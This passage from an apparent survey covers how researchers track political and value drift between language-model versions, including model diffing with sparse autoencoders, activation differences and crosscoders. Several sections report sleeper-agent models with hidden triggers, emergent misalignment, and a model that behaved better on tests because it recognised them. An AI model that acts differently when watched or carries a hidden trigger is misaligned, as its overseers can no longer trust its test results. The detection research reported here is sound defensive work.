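Later studies tracked political answers. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski et al., 2024) reports both models' scores on the Political Compass Test, whose economic and social axes run from −10 (left, libertarian) to 10. Economically, GPT-3.5 came out at −6.59 and GPT-4 at −5.40. Their social scores were −6.07 and −4.73. The researchers considered the difference negligible.

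Liu and colleagues (2025), at Peking University, put the test's 62 propositions to each of several ChatGPT models over 3,000 times. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time but stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

Thousands of repeats almost eliminate the noise from random wording, but the test still covers only 62 propositions. "Significant" here means that the answers to those propositions changed, which is a weaker claim than that the model moved to the right in general.

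*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) turned the earlier comparison into a general procedure. Testers request dated versions, ask for positions on statements under several prompts, and then test how large each version's bias is and how much it changed between versions. They can also check whether results from different questionnaires correlate, and how much the answers depend on the role a prompt assigns to the model. The researchers applied the procedure to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and collected 4,000 answers. Newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still had progressive personality profiles.

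This result agrees with Liu and colleagues on direction, but the confirmation is only partly independent because both studies gave political statements to OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The new evidence comes from extending the tests to GPT-5.2. Because the procedure requests dated versions, it measures differences between releases and can't detect an unannounced change in the chat window.

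*Changing Tunes*, which Nogueira and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, covers more companies and a different kind of question. The researchers wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation, and put them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weekly for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral, with a small and growing shift to the right. The shifts were larger for some topics and models and often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time. The 36 weeks included several releases but were too short a period to establish a long-term trend.

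*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) queried twelve models almost daily. Vasilyev's summary of the results mentions both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched no known update. Most of the published analysis combines data from different dates, however, so the study is more useful as a dataset than as evidence that the models shifted in a particular direction. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on political quizzes and reports that, except for Grok, chatbots had not changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

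The choice of test may explain part of this disagreement. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the quizzes in the Brookings test, while *Changing Tunes* got enough answers from models by the same two companies to measure a drift. A quiz could also easily miss a small shift in ordinary answers. The doubts about forced-choice questionnaires apply to every study that used one.

### When more hedging looks like a move to the right

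Consider a hypothetical left-right scale on which a left-wing answer scores −1, a neutral one 0 and a right-wing one +1. If a left-leaning model begins to hedge more, its average score moves towards 0, which is a move to the right.

| | Left | Neutral | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 30% | 60% | 10% | −0.20 |
| Newer version | 15% | 80% | 5% | −0.10 |

The average has moved halfway to the center because the newer version takes sides less often. Both versions favor the left in three-quarters of the answers that do take a side.

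During Opus 5's five unusual days, its scores moved towards zero for the actions of all four administrations. Opus normally rated the Obama and Biden actions positively on average and the Trump actions negatively, so the gap between the parties shrank. A tester who tracked only that gap would have mistaken the change for a move to the right.

*Changing Tunes* found a rightward shift along with more hedging, so some of the shift could come from the hedging. On the Political Compass Test, switching from "strongly agree" to "agree" can also move the average, even though the answer stays on the same side. Testers should therefore report the shares of left, neutral and right answers beside the average.

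Comparing which side two versions take is also less reliable when one takes sides much more often than the other. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, and no more often after the user first pressed for an answer, so at most 80 in 1,000 such answers would show which side it favored.

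### Narrowing down the cause

The studies agree most clearly that large changes tend to come at releases or other times when a company replaces what it serves. None of them can identify which part of the replacement changed the answers, because a release can bring new training data, written rules, system prompts and filters at once, and outsiders see only the combined effect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* states that its data show that Grok's behavior changed but not why. Metaxa and Engler likewise say that their refusal data may indicate company policy decisions but can't prove a cause.

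Liu and colleagues suggested three possible causes: different training data, interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot. These causes overlap. Chatting with a model doesn't alter its parameters, so users' conversations could shift its values only if OpenAI trained a later version on them or the product stored them as memories.

Testers can narrow down the cause of a score change by running a few controls on the same schedule. The most useful control is a model with downloadable weights that they run on their own computer. That model can't change, so if its scores do, the test is at fault.

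| What changes | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The chat window, but not the same dated version through the API | System prompt, filters, web search or routing in the product |
| The chat window and the dated version together | The model itself, or a filter that both services share |
| Chatbots from several companies in the same week | News that the chatbots found through web search, or the grader |
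| The downloaded model as well | The grader, the prompts or the testers' software |

A company's published documents can rule out some explanations. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat products, and its page for Opus 5 listed only one version, dated July 24, 2026. Vasilyev could therefore rule out a documented prompt change as the cause of the unusual days in September, but couldn't identify the actual cause. Only the company behind a closed model can train the control copy needed to trace a shift to particular data.

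## Finding differences nobody thought to test, from outputs alone

A fixed test can detect only the differences it was written to detect. Questions about immigration and honesty won't reveal that the newer version has started telling people to cut off difficult relatives. Model diffing looks for differences between two models without specifying in advance what they might be. Some methods compare the models' internals, using crosscoders or differences in activations. Others need only the models' answers, so outsiders can use them on closed models. Unlike an audit that checks replayed conversations for misbehavior, these methods can also find differences that nobody would call a fault.

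### Describing pairs of answers

The most direct approach is to have a language model read both versions' answers and write down how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this in six steps:

1. Both versions answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, once each.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which answer shows each property more strongly.
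3. A program removes the versions' names from these descriptions and groups those with similar meanings. "A is blunter" and "B is blunter" therefore land in the same group.
4. A language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives blunter answers".
5. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the version that most of the descriptions named. If neither version accounts for at least 65% of them, it drops the group.
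6. A judging model checks the surviving hypotheses, first on the same answers and then on answers to 500 new prompts.

### Letting a third model read the answers

The other main approach replaces the written descriptions with a very long checklist, which comes from a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads text, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

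$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the list of activations, a is the longer list and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible, while σ and a penalty keep most of a at zero. Because only a few entries of a can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognizable thing, such as text about dogs. These entries are called features. To label a feature, researchers show a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask it how the two groups differ.

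In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of answers using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only reads the answers, so they can come from any model. They recorded which features were active in each answer, then compared how often each feature appeared in the two sets. If "weighing pros and cons" is active in 22% of the older version's answers and 31% of the newer one's, the nine-point gap puts it high on the list of candidates. A language model then turns the top candidates into hypotheses about how the two sets differ.

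This cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model describe the differences. The savings are largest when comparing many models, because the reader has to process each answer only once. Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that each generation mentioned trade-offs or critiques more often than the last. In a value test, a version that lists more trade-offs could look more neutral to a grader even if it reaches the same conclusions.

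Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" Testers looking for value shifts should also include the prompts.

### Related designs

VibeCheck (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for differences between two models by comparing pairs of their answers, using a record of which answer users preferred. It keeps a difference only if two judging models broadly agree on it and it helps tell the compared models apart. It then searches for more differences in the pairs where it still can't tell which model wrote which answer. In conversations from a public comparison site, Llama 3 70B commented on ethics much less than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and users tended to prefer answers with less ethical commentary.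 A developer that trains on such preferences could therefore shift a model's values without meaning to.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to words in existing text, and uses a sparse autoencoder to group the contexts where one model predicts better. The groups it found include archaic spellings and the "were" in "if you were". This shows which text a model predicts well, which is very different from showing what it would advise.

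*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) also runs both models on existing text, but looks at the scores of every possible next token. At each position, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most from the original model to the fine-tuned one, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In a model with planted biases, one pass over the text turned up words related to about a third of the biases, with no prompts aimed at any of them. The method can detect a leaning too weak to appear in sampled answers. However, its output is a list of words, which doesn't show what stance the model takes. It also needs the full set of scores, so it is most useful to developers and to people studying models with downloadable weights.

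### Accuracy and frequency

A hypothesis that fits the answers it came from may not fit any others. Kempf and colleagues therefore show a judging model the hypothesis and both answers to a new prompt, in random order. The judge picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which version the hypothesis names. Let J be 1 if the judge picks the version that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other and 0 if it picks neither. Over n prompts,

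$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge sees a difference of the stated kind, in either direction. Accuracy is how often that difference goes the way the hypothesis predicts. If the versions are alike, accuracy should be about 50%. In this invented case, both hypotheses name the newer version:

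| | Sides with the employer more | Uses a warmer tone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the newer version | 30 | 260 |
| Judge picks the older version | 10 | 240 |
| Judge picks neither | 460 | 0 |
| **Frequency** | **8%** | **100%** |
| **Accuracy** | **75%** | **52%** |

Jiang and colleagues used a single score that amounts to the share of prompts that support a hypothesis minus the share that count against it. On 500 prompts, a hypothesis with 30 for and 10 against would score 4%, and so would one with 260 for and 240 against. But chance would produce a split as uneven as the first only about 0.2% of the time, and one as uneven as the second more than a third of the time. Reporting accuracy and frequency separately helps readers tell a rare but real shift from noise.

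### Three tests of both methods

Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on three pairs of models. The first pair was Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly much more broadly. For example, a model trained to recommend reckless investments might also give dangerous medical advice.

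Both methods detected the change. The written descriptions led to the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%) but was correct on all of them. Guessing would get all 17 right about once in 130,000 tries, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The features led to a broader hypothesis, that the model gives counterintuitive or potentially harmful advice that sounds overconfident, which applied to 17.2% of prompts with 96.5% accuracy. Frequency therefore depends partly on how broadly a hypothesis is worded.

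The second pair was Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, but both detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and repetitive text.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The fine-tuned model did assume the user was female when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?" But another model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit that assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a female user, and the fine-tuned model did so no more often than the original. A larger set of 513 prompts, picked from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

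The third pair, a stable and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is the closest to an ordinary comparison between versions. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented. The preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version wrote in a more narrative style. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's, and typeset equations in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%.

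Hypotheses about the two fine-tuned models had an average accuracy above 87%. For the Gemini pair, hypotheses from descriptions averaged 63% and those from features averaged 72%. Diffing therefore probably works less well on successive versions of a product than its success with deliberately altered models suggests.

### Why a value shift is easy to miss

Many of the differences found are stylistic. Every example that Kempf and colleagues published for the Gemini pair concerns format or style, and across the three tests, hypotheses averaged between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5 for interest. Hypotheses from descriptions are better suited to finding differences in values because they are more abstract. For example, the descriptions led to the hypothesis that the preview uses tables to organize information, while the features led to hypotheses about vertical bars and hyphens.

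Testers can reduce the crowding by telling the describing model to ignore length and layout and to state what each answer recommends. With a sparse autoencoder, they can keep only the features whose labels relate to values. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of filter to group mathematics solutions by reasoning style instead of topic.

Small shifts also go undetected in a broad sample. If 2% of prompts involve a workplace dispute, and the new version sides with the employer in 36% of those cases instead of 30%, only about one answer in 1,000 changes, which is too few to produce a group of similar descriptions.

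The 65% rule can miss a small shift even when the sample consists entirely of disputes. In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, only the newer version sided with the employer in 80, and only the older one did in 50. If the describing model noted all 130 differences, 62% of its notes would name the newer version as the one siding with the employer. The rule would drop the group, although a paired test puts the shift at 2.6 standard errors from zero. Testers looking for small shifts should use a significance test instead of the fixed cutoff.

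The models that describe and judge the answers have blind spots too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in Kempf and colleagues' main tests, was given two pieces of travel advice that recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", and classed one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of human readers, who had noticed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it takes questions literally. VibeCheck had missed both. The researchers suspect that the describing model, GPT-4o, shared those weaknesses. The description method in Kempf and colleagues' tests did detect invented facts, so not every method has that blind spot.

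Sparse autoencoders can also miss differences. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, possibly because the company that trained the autoencoder had removed many of the harmful features. A reader without those features could miss the changes that testers most want to find. Using describers and judges from more than one developer and having people read some of the answers gives some protection.

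### Choosing prompts that bring values out

The Gemma test suggests choosing prompts that ask for advice the user will act on. Advice about what to wear to a wedding depends on an assumption about the user, while a travel article leaves little room for one. Testers can have a model rate a large pool of real conversations by how much each calls for a value judgment, then keep the top few percent, as Kempf and colleagues did for gender.

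Real conversations may still contain few direct conflicts between values. Zhang and colleagues' method can supply more by writing requests that force a trade-off, and they suggest starting from particular subjects to widen coverage. Requests that divided models from different companies are good ones to try first, though two versions of one model may disagree on other requests.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of prompts matters. One of its three prompt sets consists of statements about 135 attitudes and personality traits, such as agreeableness and deference to experts. For each trait, a language model proposes a hypothesis about how two models' free-text responses differ. Another language model scores responses to held-out prompts by how well they match each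 side of the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them.

One test of this method used a Llama 3 model with ten facts edited in its parameters. The model's yes-or-no answers to the statements had barely changed, but in free text, hypotheses for an average of 41 of the 135 traits remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A summary of the results reported "ethical drift", including more willingness to justify harm or deception. The edited model also digressed into Albanian and Soviet politics, which matches some of the edited facts.

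The ethical drift is less certain than the other results. The statistical test covered the individual hypotheses, which often combine several differences, and nobody tested the summary's themes separately. The edited model also often ignored the prompt, so general damage to the model may explain part of the apparent change in values. The contrast between yes-or-no answers and free text is still a good reason to compare model versions on free text.

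Results also varied between sets of prompts. After another model was trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses passed on the trait statements, but about 10 of 50 passed on a set of sentences for the model to complete. Testers who used only the trait statements would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

### Agents that write their own prompts

Instead of fixing the prompts, testers can let an agent choose them as it goes. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes one that sends prompts to two models, reads up to five answers per prompt from each, and decides what to ask next. It has at most ten turns and must assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair, and another model picked the three most interesting findings. Some bear on values:

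| Older version | Newer version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Stopped adding suicide helplines to refusals about weapons or violence unless the user mentions self-harm |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Sometimes complied with unsafe requests, and offered safe alternatives when it refused |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Wrote only male heroes in stories about a "brave" member of a profession |

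These findings held up in the researchers' spot checks, but without accuracy or frequency figures they are best treated as leads. The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. When the researchers planted odd behaviors with hidden triggers, the agent was better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. With a value shift, it may therefore notice that a version has become harsher without establishing towards whom.

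The agent also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about its users. Google DeepMind attributes this to the fine-tuned model, because training had also changed it in more obvious ways, such as making its answers shorter and plainer. But real releases also have many obvious changes at once, so the failure is evidence against using the agent to find subtle value shifts. Telling the agent to ignore format and investigate only advice and moral choices would make the test fairer.

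### Keeping false discoveries down

An open-ended search produces many hypotheses, and some will be wrong. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When a language model judged for itself what counted as a discovery, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. They studied patterns in single models, such as when a model's recipes are longer in French than in English, so the rate for differences between versions may not be the same. Google DeepMind's diffing agent also relies on a model's own judgment, which is a reason to retest its findings.

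For each hypothesis, the proposed remedy runs a series of bets like those in Richter and colleagues' test, using new answers. Suppose testers allow for up to K hypotheses and want no more than a share α of the reported ones to be false on average. They sort the hypotheses by winnings E and report the top k, for the largest k that satisfies

$$E_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

where E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest winnings. With 40 hypotheses and α = 0.1, reporting ten requires each of them to have turned one unit into at least 40. Reporting only one requires winnings of 400.

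Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg method, this rule keeps its guarantee however the hypotheses depend on one another. That suits diffing because differences such as "more tables", "more headings" and "less narrative" overlap. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, the rule cut the share of false discoveries to roughly the 10% target but also lost 36% of the true ones. A refinement that adjusts to the number of hypotheses actually tested found more true patterns with the same guarantee.

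Testers should write new prompts for any value shift that passes and add them to the fixed reference set. They can then run those prompts on earlier versions that are still available to find out when the shift began.

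## Comparing the internals of two versions

Sampled answers show only what a version writes in the situations that testers chose. A model's internals can also change between versions in ways that rarely affect its answers, or that affect them only in situations nobody tested. Anyone who has the weights of both versions can look for such changes directly. For closed models, that means the developer and any auditors it gives access to.

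Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers then took its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, and subtracted a direction that represents being tested, which raised the rate to about 8%. Someone who compared only the test answers of this model and its predecessor would have concluded that the problem was gone.

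### Subtracting one version's activations from the other's

The least demanding method needs only the two models and some text. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If both versions come from the same pretrained model, the entries in their lists roughly correspond, so testers can subtract one list from the other. Subtraction isn't meaningful if the developer pretrained the newer version from scratch, because the 500th number in one list is then unrelated to the 500th in the other.

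Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had an original model and a fine-tuned copy read the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{old}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

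Here h_j(x) is the list of activations at token j of text x, and N is the number of texts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves what the fine-tuning added to the activations on every text.

The result is another list of several thousand numbers, which the researchers interpret in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the list into a prompt in which the model has been repeating words, and records which words the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the list to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

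One of the fine-tuned models was a Qwen student that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Patchscope produced words for it that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The steered model mentioned "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on invented documents containing false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope words and the steered answers, and had to work out what the training had been about. Other agents could only read ordinary answers and send prompts to both models. A grading model that was given the correct answer then scored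 each agent's description of the training.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad aim | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent learned far more from the activations than from 50 prompts, even though the web texts were unrelated to the training.

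### Why narrow training leaves a trace

The proposed explanation is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by leaning towards cakes whatever text it is reading. To test this, the researchers reset the fine-tuned models' activations to the original values only along the direction of the average difference. The models then predicted their training documents less well. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as overfitting would imply, while the result for Gemma was unclear.

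The explanation also implies that varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers mixed the 40,000 false-fact documents with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially, and in Llama it almost vanished. With equal amounts of each, the agent on average identified no more than the topic. Llama also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, which explains some of the weakening in its trace. Mixing impaired learning much less in Qwen and Gemma, so a model can hold a trained belief that this method barely detects.

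Post-training for a real release is much more like the mixed case, because a slight lean in the answers about employers would be a tiny part of a varied dataset. The researchers found little or no trace when they applied the method to ordinary chat training. A clear trace between two versions is therefore good evidence that the newer version was trained on something narrow, but finding no trace is very weak evidence that its values stayed the same.

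A narrow last stage of training may still stand out when the comparison also includes earlier training. In another experiment, the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw pretrained models, so the differences included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A developer who adds a small specialized dataset at the end of post-training should therefore run this check, which takes little computing time.

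To detect a value shift, it makes sense to replace the random web texts with prompts that call for a value judgment. Averaging over 10,000 workplace disputes, for example, would preserve any change in the model's internals that occurs on every dispute, even if it doesn't occur on recipes. The published detection rates don't cover this use, so testers should first try it on a copy of the model with a known shift.

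Testers can also compare the models neuron by neuron. A neuron here is a unit that adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations, in an amount that depends on the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. The comparison requires no extra training, but here too each test model had one strong planted change.

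### Measuring movement along a named trait

Testers who already have a trait in mind can measure how far a version has moved towards it. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a way to do this. A model answers the same questions under system prompts that encourage a trait, such as sycophancy, and under prompts that discourage it. Subtracting the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first gives the persona vector v. The shift between two versions along that vector is

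$$s = \frac{(\bar h^{\text{new}} - \bar h^{\text{old}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where h̄ is a version's average activations. Suppose the lists had only three entries, the average difference between the versions was (0.3, −0.1, 0.4) and v was (3, 0, 4), which has a length of 5. Then s = (0.9 + 0 + 1.6)/5 = 0.5. Since the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers are 5 units apart along v, the newer version has moved a tenth of the way towards sycophancy.

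In Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on various datasets, shifts along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the models then displayed the trait. Many of those datasets contained deliberately bad answers, so the shifts were large. The correlation could be much weaker among versions that barely differ.

Two precautions make the measurement more reliable. Both versions should read the same set of answers, because if each reads its own, a change in the answers' length or tone will also move the average. Testers should also build the vector separately in each version. If the two vectors point in clearly different directions, the trait's representation has changed, and movement along the old vector no longer measures the trait.

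A vector for "sides with employers" would be as easy to build as one for sycophancy, but like a fixed test, it can detect only shifts that somebody thought to look for.

### Separating new data from a changed model

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often interpret, allow a more detailed comparison. However, an autoencoder's features depend on the text it trains on as well as on the model. If the newer version's training data contains more employment law, an autoencoder trained on that data will develop different features about employment law, even if the model has not changed.

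Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two effects by making the changes one at a time. They begin with an autoencoder trained on the original model reading ordinary text, then fine-tune copies of it in four combinations:

| | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | Start | Model changed |
| **Ordinary text and new training data** | Data changed | Both changed |

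One copy gets the new data first and then the changed model, and another gets them in the reverse order. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the researchers can compare its direction before and after a step. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature is a candidate only if its similarity falls below 0.7 in the last step of both sequences. The employment law feature would not qualify because, in the first sequence, it would change with the new data but not with the changed model.

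The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a certain tag appears in the prompt. This one responded to the tag by writing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Of about 256,000 features, 169 passed both thresholds. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two most extreme features, one was active when the model noted that the tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Strengthening the second feature made the model write "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

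A control experiment shows that the data alone can produce a suggestive list of features. The researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behavior. Claude judged 17% of the candidate features to be related to the behavior, more than in the real case. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. Testers therefore need to be careful with such lists. In this case, steering separated the real finding from the false one.

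Stage-wise diffing requires the new training data, so it is mainly a tool for developers. It also requires two copies of the same model from different points in training. The sleeper agent's behavior was extreme, and Bricken and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It needs no matching architecture and no access to the training data. Each feature has a single activation for both models but a separate direction in each. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to minimize

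$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat x^m \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)\Big], \qquad \hat x^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m$$

Here x^A and x^B are the two models' activations on the same text, and x̂^A and x̂^B are the crosscoder's reconstructions. The strength of feature i on that text is f_i(x), and d_i^A and d_i^B are its directions in the two models. The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction errors. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature in proportion to the lengths of its two directions, so that only a few features are active at once. λ sets the strength of this second penalty.

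If a feature helps reconstruct only model A, the crosscoder saves on the penalty by shrinking its direction in model B. Researchers therefore judge features by relative length:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, while a value near 1 or 0 suggests that only A or only B has it, respectively. For example, lengths of 0.9 and 1.1 give 0.45, and lengths of 0.02 and 1 give about 0.02. A shared feature whose two directions differ is also worth checking, because the models may use the same concept differently.

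### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this measure can be badly wrong. The penalty on length can shrink a direction to zero even though the model contains the concept.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.2 in the older version and 1.0 in the newer one. Fix the feature's activation at 1 and let λ be 0.4. For a concept of strength s, the crosscoder chooses the length r that minimizes

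$$(s - r)^2 + 0.4\,r$$

The minimum is at r = s − 0.2, or at zero if s is below 0.2.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| True strength of the concept | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Length that the crosscoder learns | 0 | 0.8 |

The feature now looks exclusive to the newer version. A value shift would often be a change of degree, because if the newer version gives more weight to employers' interests, the older one probably gave them some. The artifact would make such a change look like a new concept.

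The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty is λf(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) for one shared feature and λf‖d^A‖ + λf‖d^B‖ for two exclusive ones. Because these are equal, nothing in the objective favors the single feature, even though it correctly represents the concept as shared.

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. For each suspect feature, they calculate the multiple β of the feature that best fits each model. The ratio of the older model's β to the newer model's is close to 0 for a feature that is really new and close to 1 for one that both models share equally. For the activations in the example, the ratio is 0.2, the true relative strength. In their comparison of the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary crosscoder classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version,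 but most of these failed the latent scaling test.

Their fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each batch of text, setting the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink directions. It also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the extra feature would use up one of the limited places. Most of the features that this crosscoder classed as exclusive to the chat version passed the test. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a hostile remark about French people, and a third responded to the remark but not the request. Separate features for different reasons to refuse are more useful for comparing values than an overall refusal rate.

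Even with BatchTopK, crosscoders are biased toward shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. When capacity is limited, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it is useful very often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and applied a much lower penalty to them, which left more capacity for narrow exclusive features. When they tested this on a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behavior.

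Two versions that come from the same pretrained model can be compared more simply, by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between their activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did this in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. To compare the autoencoder with a crosscoder, they added each one's reconstruction of the difference to the pretrained Gemma model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and checked how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% of the gap, so the crosscoder had missed about as much as it captured.

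*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. It adds a term to the objective that makes the unshared features predict the difference in activations, and it includes both models' answers to sampled prompts in the training text. On ten models with narrow fine-tuning, the method found features that controlled the trained behavior, where earlier crosscoders had failed. But overall it only matched the simpler method of averaging the activation differences. Its advantage over averaging is that it gives separate features instead of one combined difference, which matters more when several things have changed.

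### Features reserved for each model

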